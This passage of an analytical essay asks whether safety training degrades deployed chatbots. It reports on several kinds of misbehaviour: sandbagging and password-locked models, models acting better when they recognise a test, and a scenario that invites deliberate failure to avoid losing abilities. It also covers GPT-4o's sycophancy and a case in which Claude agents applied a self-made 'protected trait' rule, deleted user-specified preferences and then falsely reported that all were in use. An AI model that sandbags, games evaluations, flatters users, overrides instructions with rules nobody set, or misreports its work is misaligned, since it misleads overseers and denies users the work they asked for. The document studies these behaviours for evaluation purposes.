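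Most people who suspect that a commercial chatbot has lost ability can't use these methods, which require permission to fine-tune the model. That goes beyond output-only access, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* acknowledges that outside testers don't always get it. Without that permission, people can still try different prompts and include worked examples.

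Even fine-tuning could fail against a model that deliberately resisted it. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might perform well on tasks it recognized as training but still underperform elsewhere. They also caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with their own reasons to sandbag.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested can make safety training look more successful than it was. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterward.

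The models often mentioned in their written reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more likely. They therefore couldn't rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the improvement.

Some arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. If r is the share of tests that a model recognizes, then

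visible deception rate = r × rate in recognized tests + (1 − r) × rate in other tests.

Suppose a model deceives in 1% of the tests it recognizes and 15% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes 20% of tests before safety training, its observed deception rate is 12.2%. If it recognizes 90% afterward, the rate falls to 2.4%, even though the model is no more honest in either kind of test. These numbers are invented, but someone who saw only the two observed rates could not rule out this explanation for the drop.

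If a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can compare cases in which it mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't. This comparison isn't conclusive, since the model might recognize a test without mentioning it. Without access to the reasoning, a tester can instead vary how much each question looks like part of a test.

*Playing Dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies an output-only test to capability. It uses biosecurity questions, each written in a formal version that resembles an exam and a casual version that resembles an ordinary user's question. When leading models were told to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two versions. This supports changing a question's apparent purpose while keeping its content the same. But the models were following instructions, and a smaller difference could just mean that one wording was clearer.

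*Propensities Please* (2026) keeps the task the same but changes the apparent consequences of a high score. It gives a model harmless data-analysis questions but falsely says that they measure its ability to falsify research. It tells the model that it has already answered ten correctly, and that developers will remove the sabotage abilities of any model that answers more than ten correctly. A model that believes this may deliberately fail the next question. Doing so shows that the model is willing to sandbag when it sees a reason to, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't show the model sandbagged on any other test.

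## Reports of decline in deployed products

Most people who complain that a chatbot has got worse can't rerun their old questions on the old version and don't know what the company changed. In a few well-known cases, researchers or the company later worked out at least part of what had happened, which makes it possible to compare users' beliefs with the findings.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

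By the summer of 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT were convinced that GPT-4 had declined since its release in March. Some thought OpenAI had made it worse on purpose to save computing costs, which the company denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to prove the users right. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Futurism's *Model Behavior* treated the study as validation of the users' complaints.

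All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and also tested GPT-4 on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that the original study showed no loss of capability.

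In October, Chen and colleagues published a revised version of the paper that included 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their breakdown of the answers gives these counts:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly, out of 500 | 488 | 12 |
| Composites identified correctly, out of 500 | 352 | 499 |
| Total correct, out of 1,000 | 840 | 511 |

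The June version called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it scored about the same as if it had answered "composite" every time. The March version did much better, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize composites with small factors and defaulted to "prime" for the rest. The June version no longer showed this modest skill in response to the same prompt.

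Most of the drop came from missing reasoning. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the March version's replies averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged 3.9, about the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues left out that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Losing the benefit of the request therefore accounts for about 24 of the 33 points that GPT-4 lost. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same change, though they noticed that even the March version did little real reasoning. It listed the possible divisors and then declared that none of them worked, without doing the divisions.

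The study also reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. This is the formatting problem mentioned earlier, in which the June version added text around its code. The study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct.

These results can't show what safety training did, because they cover only two models and an unknown number of changes to each. Some of the results are consistent with a safety tax. Between March and June, GPT-4 went from answering 21 of 100 sensitive questions to answering 5, and it got worse at mathematics. GPT-3.5 went from answering 2 to answering 8, and its accuracy on the 1,000 numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. But on questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved from 1.2% to 37.8% while GPT-3.5 got worse. Chen and colleagues describe OpenAI's updates as opaque and suggest a different common factor behind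 the changes, a weaker tendency to follow instructions.

Researchers could tell from outputs alone that GPT-4 had changed. Critics could also use outputs to correct the first account of how it had changed, because OpenAI still offered both versions through its API and they could test the same models as the original researchers. The outputs didn't support the rumour about saving money, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't suggesting it.

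### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as about 500 million.

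The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because people tend to rate flattery highly. Similarly, people in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers from the model after RLHF.

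OpenAI believes the problem came from several training changes in the update that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it didn't report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the flattery disappeared. The explanation is still plausible, since Liang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for satisfying customers made it much less truthful.

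This is the only case here in which a company has attributed a decline to training, and it blamed training meant to please users, not training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Anyone could see the flattery in the model's replies, and a tester with both versions could have measured it by asking each to judge the same bad business plan, but only OpenAI could say which rewards it had changed.

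### Serving faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The company at first found these reports hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and described the results in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It had instead found three faults in the systems that run the model:

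- From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.
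- Also from August 25, new code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler (software that translates programs for a particular chip). At times the most probable token dropped out of consideration altogether.

Users had noticed a real problem before the company's tests detected it, partly because the first fault affected so few requests. If the systems misrouted 0.8% of requests, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test would go to the wrong servers. Even if the model got all eight wrong, its score would fall by less than one percentage point, and a paired test needs thousands of questions to detect a drop that small. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would make the drop even smaller.

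The effect was much larger for some users because the routing was "sticky", so after one of a person's requests went to the wrong server, the next would probably go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. One person could therefore truthfully report that Claude had become much worse while another, using the same model on the same day, saw nothing wrong.

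The third fault was even harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated details such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

The developer Simon Willison covered one part of the episode in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, when Anthropic admitted to a fault that had lasted 56.5 hours. He thought it notable because complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded.

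Of the three faults, only the stray foreign characters gave evidence of their cause in the text. Loss of knowledge through training would explain wrong answers, but it would not explain a Thai greeting in the middle of an English sentence. The other two faults produced ordinary bad answers, from which nobody could have inferred a routing error.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many programmers said that Claude Code had become less able to reason through long tasks and more likely to abandon them. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that much of the speculation was about deliberate weakening ("nerfing"), either to cut costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic had announced on March 26 that subscribers would use up their allowances faster at busy times,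 and it expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who filed it on the code-sharing site GitHub on April 2. It analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). A copy of the text, posted by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, includes these figures:

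| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait", "actually") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model reasoned after Anthropic stopped showing the reasoning to users. Each block of reasoning carried a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks whose text was still visible, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.971 with the reasoning's length. The estimated length of a typical block fell from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. The audit attributed the decline in quality to this reduction and suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load.

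These changes are large, and the audit is far more informative than an anecdote, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The logs come from one person's projects, and that person's way of working changed at the same time. In February, one to three sessions ran at once. By early March, five to ten or more ran at once across ten projects, and monthly requests rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. Dozens of agents working unsupervised on new projects might read fewer files per edit even if the model had not changed.

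One of the audit's most striking figures is probably misleading. A script that flagged the model's attempts to stop early or avoid blame was triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. But its author added each phrase to the script after seeing the model use it, and the audit describes the script as unnecessary in the earlier period. If nobody was running it then, it couldn't have been triggered. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the report, and ended it with a plea to have its ability to think restored. The model had no special knowledge of what Anthropic had changed, so the plea provides no evidence beyond the logs.

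Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026), he pointed instead to two other changes. Since February 9, Opus 4.6 had adjusted its own amount of reasoning, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort level. He told users how to raise it again.

That answer didn't cover every complaint. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, said he had read five transcripts from a user whose effort setting was already high. Claude had done no reasoning in the replies where it made things up, such as a version number, while the replies with long reasoning were correct. He suspected the February change was the cause. Five transcripts chosen by an unhappy user are a small sample, but the explanation relied on records of settings and reasoning that the user may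 not have been able to see.

The complaints got a second round of publicity on April 12, when the operators of BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% and second place to 68.3% and tenth place. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, he calculated a drop from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one result that nobody had repeated. Most of the 15-point drop therefore came from comparing scores on different sets of tasks.

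On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the product had got worse and named three causes.

| Change | Dates | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
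| A line in the system prompt telling the model to keep its text short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes was safety training, and none altered the model's weights. Anthropic made the first because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once when users returned to an old session, saving them time and money, but the program cleared it again at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

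At first, neither Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code nor its tests reproduced the problems. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and two unrelated changes hid it from the engineers looking for it. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic had treated such sessions as a rare case in its tests, but they were normal for Willison, who had been sceptical of complaints of decline in general. He wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) that he had eleven idle sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones.

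The line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company didn't say how many questions that test contained or how many other tests it had run, so outsiders can't calculate the probability of such a drop occurring by chance. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

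InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit closely match the three causes. The dates match less well. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The audit's data end on April 1, six days after the second change and before the third. The confirmed causes can therefore explain at most part of what the audit found. The February 9 change fits the timing better, but Anthropic didn't name it as a cause. The change in how the logs' owner worked could also explain some of the findings.

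Users were right that Claude Code had got worse and partly right about the reason, because Anthropic had lowered the model's default level of reasoning. They had no good evidence that it did so secretly to save money. Anthropic had told users about the change in a dialog box and said it made the change to reduce delay. Some commenters on Hacker News still suspected that the change to idle sessions was about costs. Users can't determine a company's motives from a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

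Anthropic says that its API was unaffected throughout, so outsiders could have narrowed down the cause by giving the same tasks to the same model through the API and through Claude Code, with the same effort setting. A gap between the two would have pointed to the tool rather than the model. Comparing fresh sessions with ones left idle for an hour could have exposed the bug.

### Complaints about refusals in 2026

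Several complaints from 2026 are more closely related to safety training because they concern refusals. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help with a story in which aliens deliver texts that cast doubt on religious history, even after the writer explained at length that it was fiction. The same model wrote the story when given the same prompts in a new conversation. The article suggests an unconfirmed explanation, that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government, which had called its Fable 5 model a security risk.

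One refusal and one acceptance of the same request show that the outcome is partly random, but not that refusals have become more common. The writer also ran dozens of prompts on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 without trouble, while newer models resisted more often. This is better evidence that the versions differ, although the requests weren't the same. Sending each of these prompts 20 times to an older and a newer model could show whether the refusal rate differs, much as the over-refusal tests do with standard prompts.

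Even a confirmed increase in refusals may not come from training. In September 2026, "Responsible AI at Work", an anonymous post on the blog The AI Downside, collected complaints from Hacker News, including one about Claude blocking work on a book of poetry. A commenter attributed the block to a copyright filter that nobody had updated since the book entered the US public domain on January 1, 2026. If so, the model's caution did not cause the block.

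According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, separate classifiers screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. API users got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback to Opus 4.8. The company Vals AI tested Fable 5 both ways on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. It scored 93.18% with the fallback, the second highest score on Vals AI's list, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which put it in 94th place.

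The trained model was the same in both calculations, so the difference of almost 38 points can't come from damage to its knowledge of science. The filter's effect was easy to miss outside the subjects it covered. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%. A biologist and an accountant who used Fable 5 in the same week could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about it, even if both described their experience accurately.

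### The sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, some developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the complaints. In one, an artist known as Astropulse used Claude to build an image model that still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while a model built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. This comparison is based on a single attempt with each assistant, and ordinary mistakes could explain the difference.

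The other complaint was better documented. Jake Kozloski runs Keeper, a dating company that had told Claude to use every preference its members gave about looks, including skin tone. He published logs that, by his account, show one of Claude's helper agents labelling ethnicity a "protected trait" and setting it aside, and another then doing the same with skin tone. Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, an agent deleted them, although a reviewing agent had said a person should decide. On November 19, Claude drafted a message assuring a manager that every preference was in use. Eleven minutes later, it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks left.

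If the logs are accurate, the text alone shows that Claude gave its employers a false report of what it had done. It is less clear whether the report was a lie, because several agents shared the work and the one that wrote the message may not have known what another had deleted. A tester could look for a lie by asking that agent, in neutral terms, which preferences the code used before it drafted the message.

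The evidence for deliberate sabotage is much weaker. Kozloski found the problem by telling Gemini to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading prompt. Gemini also summarized the logs, and Keeper chose which extracts to publish. The rule also discarded preferences about freckles because Keeper's model didn't track them, so at least part of the damage looks like careless programming. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports that Drew Breunig, another company founder, warned against treating Claude's admissions as proof because it nearly always apologizes after a session goes badly, even when its decision was right.

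Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. RBC-Ukraine quotes his explanation that Claude can be overcautious and become too attached to rules it made up for itself during long tasks. He said this also happened in Anthropic's own work. He acknowledged that the company had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities that could greatly speed up AI development, but he distinguished this from sabotaging users' work.

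Safety training is a more plausible cause in Keeper's case than in any of the others. "Protected trait" is a phrase from discrimination law, and a model trained to follow norms of conduct might well apply it where nobody had asked. An outsider could test part of this idea by giving Claude the same task many times, sometimes with skin tone and sometimes with a neutral trait such as hair length, and counting how often it drops each one. If it dropped skin tone far more often, that would show that the kind of trait affects what Claude leaves out. Showing that safety training was responsible would still require testing a version of the model without it.

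### How much weight complaints deserve

Complaints would rise even if models never changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner, declare a tie or click "both are bad". Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. People casting their first vote were also 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose that option than newcomers had been a year earlier, so the rise wasn't only due to individual users growing tired of the site.

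The researchers attribute this to rising expectations as better models appeared. Their data begin around the time users became convinced that GPT-4 had declined. Slowly growing dissatisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a model has got worse. A sudden jump in complaints is better evidence, particularly if it follows a known update, because expectations are unlikely to rise that much so quickly.

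When a product has many users, some will also see what looks like a decline purely by chance. Suppose a model fails one task in 20 at random, and a million people each give it three tasks in one day. About 125 of them will see it fail all three. If they post their results, the model will look broken, and the people for whom it worked have little reason to reply. The people who complain are also often heavy users with unusual ways of working, so they are a poor sample for estimating how common a fault is. But they may be the first to run into it, as they were with Claude Code's idle sessions.

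The content of a complaint matters more than the number of people who repeat it. Anthropic says that users who posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults of 2026. "Claude forgets what it was doing after I come back from lunch" would have given an engineer something to investigate, whereas "Claude has been nerfed" gives a conclusion without the observations behind it.

The causes that companies have confirmed are also a biased sample. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* observes that apparent declines in models often turn out to be changes in the surrounding software. But these faults are the easiest to confirm, because a company can reverse the change and see whether the problem goes away. To test safety training the same way, it would have to train a second model without the safety data, which is a lot of work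 to answer a complaint.

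## Who should have to prove what

Few companies will train a second model to answer a user's complaint, and users can't train one themselves, so many disputes about impairment end without decisive evidence. The burden of proof determines what people may claim when the evidence is inconclusive. If the burden is on the accuser, nobody should claim that safety training impaired the model, but if it is on the developer, the developer shouldn't claim that the model is as good as before.

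### The case for putting the burden on the accuser

Scores change for harmless reasons, so someone who looks for a decline will often find one. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and others in which the accuracy of reasoning models shifted by up to 9% after changes that in theory should have had no effect. Their own paired test assumes by default that the newer version is no worse, so unclear results favor the developer.

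A real decline also has many possible causes. Companies that traced declines in their products found routing errors, bugs, lower reasoning effort and rewards for pleasing users. People who blame safety training should explain why they suspect it over other causes.

Some people who claim that safety fine-tuning damaged a model make the claim impossible to refute. Suppose the developer shows that the newer version does as well as the older one on twenty tests, and the accuser replies that the damage is too deep for tests to detect. Every good answer the model gives is compatible with that reply.

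An accusation also takes much less work to make than to answer, since posting a screenshot takes a minute and training a control model can take months. A company that gave in to weak complaints might relax its safety training for no benefit, and its model would then help more people with fraud or weapons.

### The case for putting it on the developer

The developer has nearly all the evidence, including the earlier checkpoints, the training data and a record of what changed, while the accuser may have a few saved replies. If the accuser must prove everything, a developer can protect itself by withdrawing old versions and publishing nothing. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control. Lack of access also hinders people who want to check a claim of impairment.

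The developer also chose to change the model and earns money from the result. It may know about a loss before its users do. For example, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort before users complained about that setting.

Finally, the complaint isn't far-fetched. In the experiments described earlier, safety training cost some models almost nothing and others nearly half their mathematics score.

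### How each side can reply

A defender of the developer could say that a profit motive for hiding a loss isn't evidence that a loss occurred. The largest losses came from training a model only on a thousand short refusals, which companies with broad training mixes don't do. No developer can show that its model lost nothing, because a model has too many skills to test them all.

A developer can name the skills that matter to its users and show that any loss in each is smaller than a stated amount. It should also bear some of the burden of ruling out other causes of an apparent decline, because it knows whether it changed the weights, the prompt or a filter, while the accuser can only guess. Because outputs are noisy, it is reasonable to expect the accuser to run a proper test, which anyone with access to both versions of the model can do.

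The complaint about irrefutable claims is valid, but it doesn't apply to "the model got worse at algebra", because good algebra scores would count against that claim. If the accuser then claims damage that no test could reveal, that is a new claim, and the accuser should keep the burden of proving it, however secretive the developer is.

### Why finding no significant drop is not enough

A developer that compares its checkpoints and finds no significant difference may announce that safety training did no harm. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in medicine. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. With so few patients, they had a 5% chance of detecting the difference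 they considered worthwhile. Their results were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Small benchmarks such as AIME24, which has 30 problems, can be just as uninformative. If 10% of the answers flip between two versions of a model, only three answers change, and even if all three are losses, the paired test gives a p-value of 1/8. The developer could have known before looking at the answers that three flips can't produce a significant result.

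Several weak tests can each miss a loss that their combined results would reveal. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five showed a significant benefit, but the combined results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

Repeating a small test doesn't make it good evidence of no harm. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticize projects that count two non-significant studies of the same effect as a successful replication. Researchers can almost always get this result by making both studies small enough.

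An ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it (Halsey 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*), so a developer that wants to claim no meaningful loss needs a different calculation.

### Making "no material loss" a claim to prove

When it would be wrong to leave seriously ill patients untreated, a company can't compare its new drug with a placebo, so it compares the drug with an established one and tries to show that the new one isn't much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the method. The company chooses a margin M before the trial. The statistical test starts by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least M, and the company has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption.

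For a language model, write

L = older version's accuracy − newer version's accuracy.

The developer shows non-inferiority if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss L lies below the margin M. An accuser shows that the model got worse if the whole interval lies above zero. Both tests can fail on the same data, because the interval can extend from below zero to above M.

Suppose a company asks both versions 1,000 questions and finds 55 losses and 45 gains. The estimated loss is 10 questions, or 1 percentage point. With Kübler and colleagues' formula for the variance, the standard error is

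√[(0.055 + 0.045 − 0.01²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.01,

which is also 1 point. The interval therefore runs from about −1 to 3. The accuser can't say that the model got worse, because the interval includes zero. If the company had set a margin of 2 points, it couldn't say that the model was not materially worse, because the interval includes losses of more than 2.

Other results would give different verdicts:

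| Questions | Lost | Gained | Estimated loss (points) | 95% interval | Shows a loss? | Rules out a loss of 2 points or more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 45 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 65 | 35 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 550 | 450 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the accuser and the developer are both right, because the model got worse but by less than the margin. The FDA describes the same outcome for a new drug, which can be measurably worse than the old one and still pass.

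An inconclusive result still contains some information. Halsey recommends likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If 10% of answers flip with or without a loss, 55 losses and 45 gains are about 1.6 times as probable with a true loss of 1 point as with no loss. The same counts are about five times as probable with no loss as with a 3-point loss. The company therefore has fairly good evidence against a 3-point loss but no evidence against a 1-point loss.

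### Choosing the margin and checking the test

The choice of margin can decide whether a company passes. The interval in the example has an upper limit of 2.96 points, so the company would fail with a margin of 2 and just pass with a margin of 3. A company that picks its margin after seeing the scores can nearly always pass.

Round numbers aren't a good basis for a margin. Kübler and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for using an arbitrary figure when they treated accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible. The European Medicines Agency requires drug companies to justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no single rule can cover every situation. A 2-point loss might hardly matter in a program that suggests recipes but be unacceptable in one that checks prescriptions.

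The FDA's approach suggests one way to choose the margin. The largest margin it considers is the entire known benefit of the older drug, and companies usually have to preserve part of that benefit. Huang and colleagues' model gained 26.4 points on MATH500 from reasoning training. If a developer decided that safety training should preserve 90% of that gain, the margin would be 2.6 points. Training on SafeChain lowered the model's score by 4.2 points. Unless the measured loss was too high by chance, the model would have failed however many questions the test contained.

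Stricter margins require larger tests. If the true loss is zero and 10% of answers change between right and wrong, a developer needs about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 7,800 with a 1-point margin. Small samples therefore count against the developer. With few questions, a developer is likely to fail a non-inferiority test, whereas an ordinary significance test is likely to detect no loss and make the model look unharmed.

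A large test can also miss a loss if its questions are poorly chosen. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity", and warns in its regulations that two drugs can look similar because both work or because neither does. Two versions of a model can likewise score the same on questions so easy that a damaged model would pass, or so hard that both versions guess.

Drug companies often can't include a placebo group, so they have to rely on past trials to argue that their test was sensitive enough. A model developer can check sensitivity directly by weakening a copy of the model by about the amount that matters, for example by compressing it, and seeing whether the test detects the loss. If a developer reports no loss without doing this check, its test may have missed one.

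This matters most for honesty. Several lie detectors described earlier did little better than guessing when researchers had trained a model to lie. A developer who used one of them before and after safety training and found no difference would learn very little. The developer should first show that the detector catches a copy of the model trained to deceive in the way people are worried about. Even then, the result covers only that kind of deception.

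The method can be used to show that a treatment works, or that its risks are no worse than another's. The FDA's guidance covers only effectiveness, but a newer draft guideline from the EMA covers both uses.

### How much the starting probability matters

People who see the same test result can reasonably disagree if they started with different expectations. Suppose a test flags 80% of impaired models and 10% of unimpaired ones. If 200 of 1,000 safety updates impair a model, the test flags 160 of those 200 models and 80 of the other 800, so a flagged model has a 67% chance of being impaired (160 of 240). If only 50 of 1,000 updates impair a model, the test flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, and the chance is about 30% (40 of 135).

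A clean result is more reassuring in both cases, lowering the chance of impairment from 20% to about 5%, or from 5% to about 1%. A second alarm from an independent test would raise the 30% to about 77%, but a repeat of the same test isn't independent. If the test reacts to a safety-trained model's writing style, it will probably do so every time.

Experiments give a rough starting probability for a loss of capability. In 8 of the 24 combinations of model and safety data that Zhang and colleagues tried, the average reasoning score fell by more than 2 points. Without the fixed refusals, which few developers would use alone, the count was 5 of 20. These results are only weak support for a starting probability of 20% or higher for a loss of that size, because noise probably accounts for some of the drops, and the models were small and received safety data as a separate final stage. The Tulu 3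 developers found little effect when safety data were part of a broad mix, which suggests a lower probability for models trained that way.

The developer knows which kind of training it used, but the accuser often doesn't. Publishing the recipe would help settle how likely a loss of capability or honesty was before considering any test evidence, even if the developer published no test scores.

A developer's silence about its scores can also be evidence of a loss, though weak evidence. Suppose developers publish their before-and-after scores 60% of the time when they find no loss and 20% of the time when they find one. Silence is then twice as likely after a loss, so it would raise a starting probability of 20% to 33%. That justifies asking more questions, but it is far from enough for a finding against the company, which may be protecting trade secrets.

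### When the burden should move

It seems fair to ask the accuser for evidence first, but only evidence that an outsider can gather. If the fine-tuned model scores significantly worse than the original on the same questions, and does so again on new questions, with refusals counted separately, that should be enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer. Replication matters because the accuser may have tried many sets of questions and reported the worst result. If the accuser fixes a new set in advance, an unchanged model has only about a 5% chance of failing it by luck.

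An accuser who has shown a drop shouldn't also have to prove that safety training caused it, because outsiders can't train the model needed to test that. They also can't compare scores if the developer has withdrawn the older version. When only the developer can run the decisive comparison, the developer should run it or let someone else do so. If both versions are still public, the accuser has no such excuse for not comparing their scores.

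The developer's duty to provide evidence should grow in steps, because demanding everything at once would justify the objection about cost. The first step is to publish both checkpoints' marks for each question, which costs little. If the marks confirm the drop, the developer could try to recover the score by giving both versions the same better prompts and a little extra training. The last step is to train a control without the safety data. This control can be a smaller model made with the same recipe; Zahraei and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model for their comparison. A small control can't prove what happened in a large model, but it is much better evidence than the developer's assurance.

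How sure anyone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. It makes sense to act on a suspicion when

probability of impairment > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing).

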